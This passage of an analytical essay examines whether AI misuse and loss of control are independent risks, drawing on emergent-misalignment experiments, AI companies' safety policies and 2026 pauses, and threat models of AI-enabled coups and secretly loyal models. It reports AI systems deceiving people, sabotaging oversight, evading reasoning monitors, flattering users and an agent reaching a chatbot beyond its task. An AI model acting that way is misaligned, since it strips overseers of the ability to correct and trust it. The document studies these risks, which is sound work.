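To find out why, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", became much more active after the training. Strengthening it artificially made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. So training on one kind of bad answer seems to strengthen a general tendency that the model already had.

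This matters if misuse is defined as a system doing what its user asks. Suppose a fraudster trains a model to give his victims bad financial advice. If he later asks the same model about his health, it may give him harmful advice too. Training the model for his harmful purpose has made it less likely to do what he wants, so the two questions are not causally independent in this case. The case also starts as misuse and produces misalignment.

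Avoiding the side effect may be difficult. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different training schedules for one harmful task and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues on a defence that limits how far training can change a model. The defence reduces the misalignment but also makes the model perform worse, which is a small piece of evidence for the trade-off assumed in the racing models.

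But much harmful use would not trigger the effect, because a hacker who persuades an existing model to help him does not train it. Removing a model's refusals also seems to differ from teaching it to give bad answers. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It gave bad responses in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned until they trained it on wrong advice. An owner who removes a model's refusals may therefore get a model that helps with harmful requests and still obeys him.

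Zhang and colleagues report that misalignment also varies from one test question to another, and that the original model's internal activity on a question helps predict how misaligned the trained model's answer will be. Training on ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only under certain conditions, such as when the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is also not the same as loss of control. In these tests the models wrote objectionable answers, but they did not stop anyone from retraining them. Retraining with about 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But an owner has to notice the problem first, and a criminal who checks only whether his model gives convincing bad advice might miss it.

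These experiments test how an owner's choice of training affects a system's wider behaviour. They provide little evidence about competition, because a company in a hurry has no reason to train its model on deliberately bad advice. But it might reward a model for passing tests without checking how it passed them. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real programming tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight. Of all the results here, this comes closest to connecting careless development with weaker control. The experiments don't show whether competition makes companies leave such flaws in place, or whether the sabotage would work against an owner trying to stop it.

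## Checking the calculation against what AI companies did

Experiments can show that people copy a careless rival, or that careless training changes a model. Only the conduct of companies that build advanced AI can show whether these things happen in practice, and that conduct is easy to misread. For example, a company may weaken a safety rule in the same month as a rival's launch even though it had planned the change for a year.

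A company's own stated reason is therefore better evidence than timing. It is not conclusive, because a company looks better if it can blame rivals for a dropped promise or present a pause as a sacrifice. It also matters what the company would have done without rivals. Uber's two braking systems, for example, could have interfered with each other even if Uber had had no competitors.

Precaution is also different from controllability. Precaution is what an owner does, such as testing, monitoring and waiting, while controllability is how far the owner can direct, correct and stop the resulting system. In the first section's invented example, less precaution always meant less control, because each quarter of testing halved the chance of losing control. But a real company might skip a test that would have found nothing, and its system would be no harder to stop.

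### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards each level of capability required and committed the company to pausing development. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made that commitment conditional on what other companies do.

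Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

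The stated reason is thus competition, and an appendix to the policy partly shows what Anthropic would do if it had no competitors. The commitments in the appendix cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Anthropic's situation | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
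| Competitors are close, with strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | Delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| Competitors are close, without such evidence about all of them | No commitment to delay |

The appendix does not list the last situation, which racing models describe. All three rows could involve the same company and technology, with only the rivals differing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose rivals can see its capability also takes more precautions as its lead grows. Anthropic's argument about careful developers losing influence is close to Tan's saviour premium for players who think their own system is safer.

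Competition was not the only argument for the change. The blogger thezvi, who criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes there that Holden Karnofsky advocated the new version because he thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Anthropic also writes that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. Both arguments would apply to a company with no rivals, so they can explain why Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards in advance, but not why it promises to wait longer when it is ahead.

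Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is good evidence that competition changed what one company was willing to promise, but it does not identify any model that Anthropic trained or released with fewer precautions as a result. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected. The new version of the policy added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and the company said it still expected to keep up its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever other companies did. The appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4, from July 2026.

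### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had allowed a similar adjustment ten months earlier. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

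Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI wrote that the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it still lets the least careful company determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 40. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI may drop to 41. If the rival were at 60, OpenAI would have to stay above 60 with the same system.

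The condition about overall risk matters more, and it works differently for misuse and loss of control. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, especially if the two models are equally capable, so relaxing them may barely increase the risk of misuse. But one system's escape does not make another's harmless. If the rival's system has a 10% chance of escaping and OpenAI's has a 2% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 12%. If OpenAI lets its risk rise to 9%, it is still more careful than the rival, but the combined chance rises to about 18%.

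Read consistently, the clause would therefore let OpenAI relax protections against misuse far more readily than protections against escape. This supports the split, because the same competitive pressure would justify different responses to the two dangers. But the two are still not causally independent, since a rival's conduct can change how carefully OpenAI guards its models.

Being allowed to lower safeguards doesn't show that OpenAI lowered them. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews would be a change in the precautions OpenAI actually takes, but their cause is unclear. OpenAI's framework attributes the move towards automated tests to more frequent releases, and those to advances in reasoning that let it improve models with less training. A company without rivals could also have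 used those advances to release models more often, though it would have had less reason to hurry.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

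OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

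Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The sycophancy of OpenAI's model was misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the company's published specification prohibited it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The mechanism resembles the one in El and Zou's experiment, where models followed their instructions slightly less faithfully after learning from messages an audience preferred.

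The link to competition is much weaker. OpenAI never mentions rivals in its long account, though it has little reason to admit that they made it hurry, so the omission doesn't rule competition out. But a monopolist that wanted people to enjoy its product could have made the same mistake with the same buttons. Blaming competition would require some evidence that, without rivals, OpenAI would have spent another week on its testers' doubts.

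OpenAI did not lose control of the model either. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. By Stix and colleagues' definitions, this was a deviation, the mildest of their three grades.

The incident also showed that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for deception and invented facts too, but mainly to track progress. It had prepared more thoroughly for misuse than for a model that behaved in ways nobody wanted, and afterwards it promised to let such behaviour block a launch as well. A defender of the split could reasonably reply that this is why companies need to check for the two risks separately.

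### When the companies stopped

The events of late 2026 seem to count against the racing models, because companies with close rivals repeatedly slowed themselves down. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and that it paused some of the work. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. *Path to Astra* describes a model that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

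OpenAI also began rewriting the framework after a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. This is a rare real figure for something researchers have to assume in the racing models, that safety uses up resources a company could spend on getting ahead.

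In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

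At the end of that month, Hale reported that OpenAI had pulled its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026). OpenAI later said it had wanted more time to meet its own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Anthropic temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access, as Exame also reports. On 30 November it announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on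 safety by January.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because the gap between American developers is rarely longer than a few months, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the gap between American developers, and OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth. The companies gave up at most this much, because their staff could do other useful work in the meantime.

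The pauses show that a company in a race will sometimes stop first. Anthropic's delay is the clearest example. It waited even though its rivals were only a few months behind or ahead, so it could hardly claim the kind of lead that would have obliged it to wait under its own policy.

They are weaker evidence against the models themselves, because the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues predict restraint once the danger is great enough. Companies that had just seen their own systems break rules may have raised their estimate of the danger.

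The pauses also don't show what the companies would have done without rivals, since they might have stopped for longer. In Gan's illustrative model, the rule that serves the companies' joint interests would slow them down by 51 months, and six weeks is less than 3% of that. A six-week delay could therefore occur under strong competitive pressure or under none.

### Did caution pay for itself?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can make safety profitable. If so, the pauses might have been good business, which would make them weak evidence of how companies behave when safety reduces their profits.

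There are signs that acting more cautiously can benefit AI companies commercially. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. That confidence has commercial value to a company that sells AI to businesses and governments. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay.

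The rise in Anthropic's share price is hard to interpret, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and Amodei announced the delay in a long essay that also called for new laws. Investors may have liked the prospect of rules that slow down rivals, or bought for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the rise suggests that the delay did not frighten them.

News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for common standards on 30 November, partly because its September stop had hurt its competitive position. Common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground. If OpenAI's caution had won it enough business to make up for the harm, it would not need its rivals to be equally cautious. But established companies can also want common rules because the rules favor them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays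 New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of Amodei's proposals said tighter regulation might restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards.

The commercial explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because customers mainly reward safety they can see. A customer may well leave a company whose agents break into other people's systems, so OpenAI had business reasons to act after its incidents. According to Amodei, Anthropic's delay was not a response to any particular failure.

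### What the owners say about the pressure

The heads of both companies say that control depends partly on how companies behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster".

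Here Amodei, who decides how to build such systems, directly denies causal independence. His statement is also general, and he has an interest in it because it implies that a careful company does good by staying in business.

He also explains why he would not stop altogether. One reason, as quoted by WPXI, is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is enmity, since he considers a rival's success much worse than his own. His concern about who controls AI limits how long he will wait in order to keep it controllable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

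InfoCom reports that OpenAI presents its September stop as an example of the safety decisions it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A team in the 2013 model is in a similar position, because it chooses its safety level without seeing what the others chose.

Yet OpenAI also sees benefits in rivalry. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman had warned in September against both losing control of AI and leaving its power with a few organisations. If Altman and Brockman are right, weakening competition could make AI easier to control but leave fewer people in charge of it. A company that already has a large share of the market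 may find it easy to argue for competition, since it does not have to give anything up.

### From pauses to proposals

OpenAI's pauses mostly ended within weeks. Exame reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delay was still in effect at the start of December.

Calls for coordination grew in the meantime. Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between governments and industry, and international cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported it. By November, Amodei was arguing that voluntary action would not be enough. He wants laws that require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, and that let authorities block unsafe releases.

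One of the Anthropic CEO's proposals, described by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits'*, is a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. This difference fits the pattern in its scaling policy, where the company commits to less on its own than it recommends for all companies, although it calls the shorter wait an experiment.

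OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the main criterion would be whether developers can reliably monitor the model. Under such a rule, a company could no longer get ahead by neglecting safety, as it can in the racing models.

To apply the proposal, companies need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom, again citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not specify who would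 enforce the limits.

These gaps are serious if Fudenberg and Koh are right that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities. A company could improve its model's reasoning without the agreed measure showing it, and its rivals would have to guess whether it had. By the start of December, the companies had moved from separate pauses to rather similar proposals, but they still had no rule that would stop any of them from racing.

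### Did the systems become harder to control?

More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to the news site Axios in November. According to Exame's account of the Axios report, employees said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in internal tests. In its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that in some tests the model evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

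None of these accounts cites competition as the cause. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. This is the best case for treating controllability as a separate question, because if capability itself makes systems hard to control, a sole owner with no rivals would face the same problem with the same model.

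But a sole owner might not build that model in the same year. If monitoring research takes time no matter how much a company spends, faster capability growth means less of it will be finished when each new model arrives. Competition could then weaken control even if no company skips a test.

The evidence for this indirect route is thin, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI, its researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from the help of AI. Rivalry may be one reason Anthropic uses AI so heavily in its research, but a monopolist would also want faster research.

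The evidence that competition lowers precaution is considerably better. Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason it dropped its promise to pause unconditionally, and OpenAI has a written procedure for responding to a careless competitor. But this evidence is more about what companies promise than what they do, and the pauses show that they sometimes do more than they promised.

There is no documented case of competition making a particular system less controllable, meaning harder to direct, correct or stop. Such a case would need records showing that a company skipped a specific check because of a rival, that the check would have found a fault, and that the fault made the system harder to correct. The GPT-4o update is the closest case. A test for flattery would probably have caught the problem, but there is no evidence that OpenAI lacked one because of a rival, and the company fixed the model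 in about a day.

Finding no case is only moderate evidence that none exists. Most of the public record is what the companies chose to publish, and a company that had cut a test to beat a competitor would have little reason to write about it.

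## Checking the reverse effect: when better control makes misuse easier

The racing models and the companies' conduct both concern how owners affect controllability. Causal independence also fails if there is an effect in the other direction, where making AI easier to control changes what owners can do with it. Much safety research aims at better control, but an obedient system is useful to anyone it obeys, including someone who wants to be a dictator.

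Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, makes this argument about AGI. Following Paul Christiano, he calls a system aligned if it always tries to do what its operators want. A completely aligned AGI therefore does whatever its operators want, however bad that is. If it is also far more intelligent than any human, it may give its operators more power than nuclear weapons would.

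Friederich sketches three ways this could go wrong. Operators could use the system as a weapon, or use it to set up a dictatorship that surveillance protects from rebellion. In the third, a dictator hands the system more and more decisions until it is in charge, so what began as misuse ends as loss of control. He calls each scenario extremely speculative. He is more confident that some catastrophic misuse would happen in time, because even benevolent operators can change their minds or lose their positions to worse people.

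He also thinks misalignment is mainly a danger of the transition to AGI and nearly disappears once people know how to build aligned systems, whereas the danger of people misusing aligned systems lasts as long as those systems exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that the transition carries a single 10% chance of disaster and that aligned AGI then carries a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse every year. The cumulative chance of catastrophic misuse would pass 10% in the eleventh year and reach 63% over a century. An optimist could reply that the yearly chance would fall as societies learned to govern the technology.

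### A dilemma with a way out on paper

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Friederich's worry alongside the more familiar one about misaligned systems. They define AGI as a system better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to take it from people.

They consider two objections. The first is that seizing power has drawbacks, and a more specialised method might serve the system's goal better. The second is that a system might act on a bundle of learned habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They reply that a sufficiently superior system could acquire power easily, and that any system able to plan would notice that power is useful. They claim only that the argument is credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive experimental evidence.

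An aligned AGI avoids loss of control but lets whoever commands it dominate everyone else. Both success and failure at alignment therefore seem to risk catastrophe.

To see whether the dilemma is inescapable, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as a match between the system's goals and those of some group *A*, the alignment target. *A* might be a company's directors, the system's users or the citizens of a country. The interests of people outside *A* have no weight in the system's goals, so those goals don't limit how badly it may treat those people for *A*'s benefit.

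If *A* includes every being with moral standing, nobody is left outside it to dominate. The dilemma therefore depends on whom people align the system with and is not logically necessary.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might not seize power, but also not be obedient enough to carry out a plan for world domination. It could also pose both dangers, by reliably carrying out one catastrophic instruction and later seizing power itself.

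The last distinction is between static and dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with *A* if its goals match *A*'s current goals, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching when *A*'s goals change. Suppose a president has a system that shares his goal of winning the next election lawfully. He loses and decides to stay in office anyway. A dynamically aligned system would help him stay. A statically aligned one would keep the goal of a lawful election, so he could not use it for his new plan. But if he had instead realised that his old policies were harmful, he would have had just as much trouble getting the statically aligned system to drop them.

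Dynamic alignment is close to controllability, because people can redirect the system after building it. Safety researchers often aim for "corrigible" systems, which accept correction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can correct such a system can also repurpose it, even to cause a catastrophe.

### Who could turn each technique to harm?

In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still expect a trade-off, because the techniques that align a system work for many different goals. A company might align its model with all of humanity, and someone else could then use the same technique to align the model with himself. How much a technique adds to the risk of misuse depends largely on who has the access needed to use it.

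In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use the second model's scores to train the first. Companies use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a criminal, and companies train for harmlessness to offset that. But anyone who can train the model further can repeat the process with different preferences. Some companies let customers train their models further over the internet, and a small amount of extra training can undo the original safeguards.

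Constitutional training replaces most of the human raters with a language model that judges answers by written principles. It requires the same access but less labour, so someone who wants a propaganda model no longer has to find people willing to rate propaganda all day. The 2022 paper that introduced the method acknowledged that this could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

OpenAI's researchers strengthened and weakened the "toxic persona" by editing a model's internal representations, and the same method can make a model more honest or more deceptive. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer can use it if the weights are secret. If someone publishes or steals the weights, many more people can use it.

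Ordinary users cannot apply any of these techniques to a closed model, but they can try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safeguards. In 2025 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung saw no compelling reason to expect companies to learn to prevent this. Developers are still in the strongest position, because they can use all three techniques on their own systems, and a government or criminal group might force them to.

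Part of this dependence is true by definition. If misuse means that a system does what a harmful person asks, nobody can misuse a system that never does what anyone asks. The trade-off also requires that further improvements in alignment keep increasing the danger of misuse, which may be false for simple crimes. If a model already writes convincing fraudulent emails, better alignment makes it only slightly more useful for fraud but might make it much less likely to deceive its developer. The trade-off is more plausible for a plan with thousands of steps, which fails unless the system stays reliable throughout.

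Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their assessment is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They do not estimate how large the trade-off is.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

A coup is a demanding plan. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse, which is one reason power stays spread out.

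AI systems that do this work and obey one person would remove that protection. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him. He would not need to control every weapon in the country, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to plot a coup are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The AI they describe surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, so a plotter with exclusive access to it could plan better than anyone trying to stop the coup.

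Nobody has staged such a coup, so this is a threat model and not a finding. It does show how controllability could affect whether an owner attempts a coup, as well as whether he succeeds. For example, a general who suspects that his drones will ignore his orders or attack him has a good reason not to try.

A commenter on the post argues that a coup would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotter would have to trust his AI systems, because most people would oppose his aims and he would struggle to find people to check the systems for him. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power they had seized for him.

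The AI systems might also leave him in office for a while because a human leader would be useful in international politics. This could be called either a human takeover or an AI takeover. It starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once he can no longer stop the systems, but he might not find that out until they refused an order.

### Why a hidden loyalty looks like misalignment

A plotter might also secretly build the obedience into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused this intentionally.

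Davidson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government project to build superintelligence in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes it on to its successors. Security tests don't detect the loyalty, and the army starts using drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

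Reeves has the systems he wanted, but from the army's point of view they are misaligned, because they behaved well in tests while pursuing a goal that nobody in the army gave them. A drone that accidentally developed its own goal during training could look just the same until it acted.

The difference is how the drone got its goal and who can still call it off. Reeves can, so the system is still under someone's control. If he died, or the system stopped responding to his commands, no one would control it.

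An investigator who found the hidden goal might not know which case it was. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), the principal may have concealed the loyalty from the developer too, so the developer's staff might not know either. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who plant such a goal by tampering with training data. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee, a misaligned AI system or some combination. If an AI planted the goal for its own purposes, there may be no human principal to find.

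Hidden loyalties differ in when they operate and how much they leave to the model's judgement. At one extreme, a model might insert a particular security flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. At the other, it would constantly work out what would help its principal and act on that. The first kind is easier for the principal to rely on but does little by itself. The second kind is the most dangerous because it could help run a coup, but to do so the model would have to be very well aligned with one person, understanding that person's wishes and serving them even when nobody was watching.

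Evidence for simpler versions already exists. Kwon and colleagues write that people can already train secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that audits that examine only a model's answers miss them. They also mention a widely available model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. By Forethought's definition, this is a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it on purpose and did not disclose it. If the behavior arose by accident, it is ordinary misalignment, though users would have received the same answers either way.

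### What protection from owners costs

People who want aligned AI without the risk of a coup have proposed systems that refuse some orders, a wider alignment target, and checks on developers. Each of these proposals makes the AI harder for somebody to direct, correct or stop.

| Protection | Directing the system | Correcting it | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals the owner can train away | Harder for some tasks | No harder | No harder |
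| Refusals that survive retraining | Harder for some tasks | Much harder | No harder, if it still accepts shutdown |
| Alignment with everyone | No single owner can do it | Very hard | Possibly very hard |
| Several people must approve changes | Slower | Slower | No harder, if any one of them can do it |

Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggests also training them to have some notion of their purpose and to resist attempts to subvert it. He asks why companies need to produce "helpful-only" models, which lack such refusals, at any stage of training. A respondent agrees that companies could probably do without them for internal work. They could make obedient versions for particular safety tests and delete them afterwards.

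Refusals can stop customers from misusing a model, but they stop its owner only if they survive retraining. If they do, engineers would also be unable to correct a model that had learned to refuse the wrong things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the same problem with systems so robust that nobody can redirect them, since any mistake in their original goals would be permanent.

A system could instead refuse to take part in a coup but still let people switch it off. The plotter gains little from an army of stopped drones, and everyone else keeps the most important part of control. This works only if he cannot retrain the drones first.

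Friederich prefers a wider target, an AGI that serves society across generations and is independent enough to resist any individual who tries to take it over, rather like a university system or a constitutional court. He accepts that it might develop its own preferences, for instance about how people organise markets, and expects people to go along with them voluntarily because they benefit.

People would then influence AGI about as slowly and indirectly as they influence a court. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one critic objects to giving AI a fixed set of values mainly because nobody could reverse the decision if the values turned out to be terrible. He also expects that a sufficiently powerful system with fixed values would begin by taking over, because many people would disagree with its values and it could not otherwise enforce them. He prefers systems that humans can adjust,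 but he worries that one controlled by a single government would ignore everyone in other countries, and he suggests that the United Nations might have to control it.

There is also a political obstacle. The first people to command an aligned AGI would have to give it up, and Friederich thinks persuading them may be impossible.

Checks on developers divide the authority to command the system without making it less obedient. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five executives has a 2% chance of attempting a coup. If any one of them can retrain the system alone, the chance that at least one tries is almost 10%. If retraining requires two of them and their intentions are independent, the chance that at least two try is about 0.4%. The company could still let any one of them switch the system off, so an emergency stop would take no longer. But real executives choose their colleagues,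 so one who plans a coup is more likely to have an ally among the others than this calculation assumes.

Outside supervisors can be partisan too. One commenter describes a cynical scenario in which politicians respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Some might speed up the race with China because they fear a rival will dominate.

Friederich doubts that legal limits would restrain a political leader who already commands an aligned AGI, because other people might be too weak to enforce them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argue that he could not remove all of them alone and might never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. Both positions imply that the safeguards must be in place before AI systems are powerful enough to help someone seize power.

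### Weighing one risk against the other

If better control lowers the risk of losing control of AI but raises the risk of misuse, someone has to judge how bad each outcome would be. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* considers the possibility that a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one. In that case, a coup would be less bad than leaving any chance of an AI takeover above 10%.

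Another participant objects that a successful coup is evidence about alignment. If the AI systems seized a country and handed it to the plotter as instructed, they were probably obedient, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in cases where a coup would succeed, then in those cases the coup replaces an expected loss of 5 with a certain loss of 10. The post also rejects the assumption behind the argument, suggesting that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

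The same tradeoff applies to ordinary research decisions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not want to abandon alignment, and say a technique that increases misuse risk may still be worth using if it reduces loss-of-control risk enough. They want technical alignment papers to briefly assess how malicious people could use the method, and they want companies to test for misuse by their own developers.

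The trade-off gives some support to the split, because a technique could not lower one risk and raise the other if they were the same risk. It also shows why managing the two risks separately can fail. Suppose a company that regards a coup and an AI takeover as equally bad is considering two techniques.

| Chance of disaster (invented) | AI takeover | Coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 10% | 1% | 11% |
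| First technique only | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Both techniques | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The company does best by adopting only the first technique. A team responsible only for preventing an AI takeover would adopt both, while a team responsible only for preventing coups would reject both.

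## Checking the order in time: does ownership come first and control later?

A company would not have to weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of an AI takeover if the two dangers arrived at different times. Hawking and colleagues proposed such an order in 2014, writing that AI's short-term impact depends on who owns it and its long-term impact on whether it can be controlled. Readers can take this as a forecast that ownership problems will appear first, as advice to work on them first, or as a claim that ownership stops mattering once systems are capable enough. Someone can accept the forecast and still reject the advice, because a problem that arrives late may take a long time to solve.

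### Which problems appear first?

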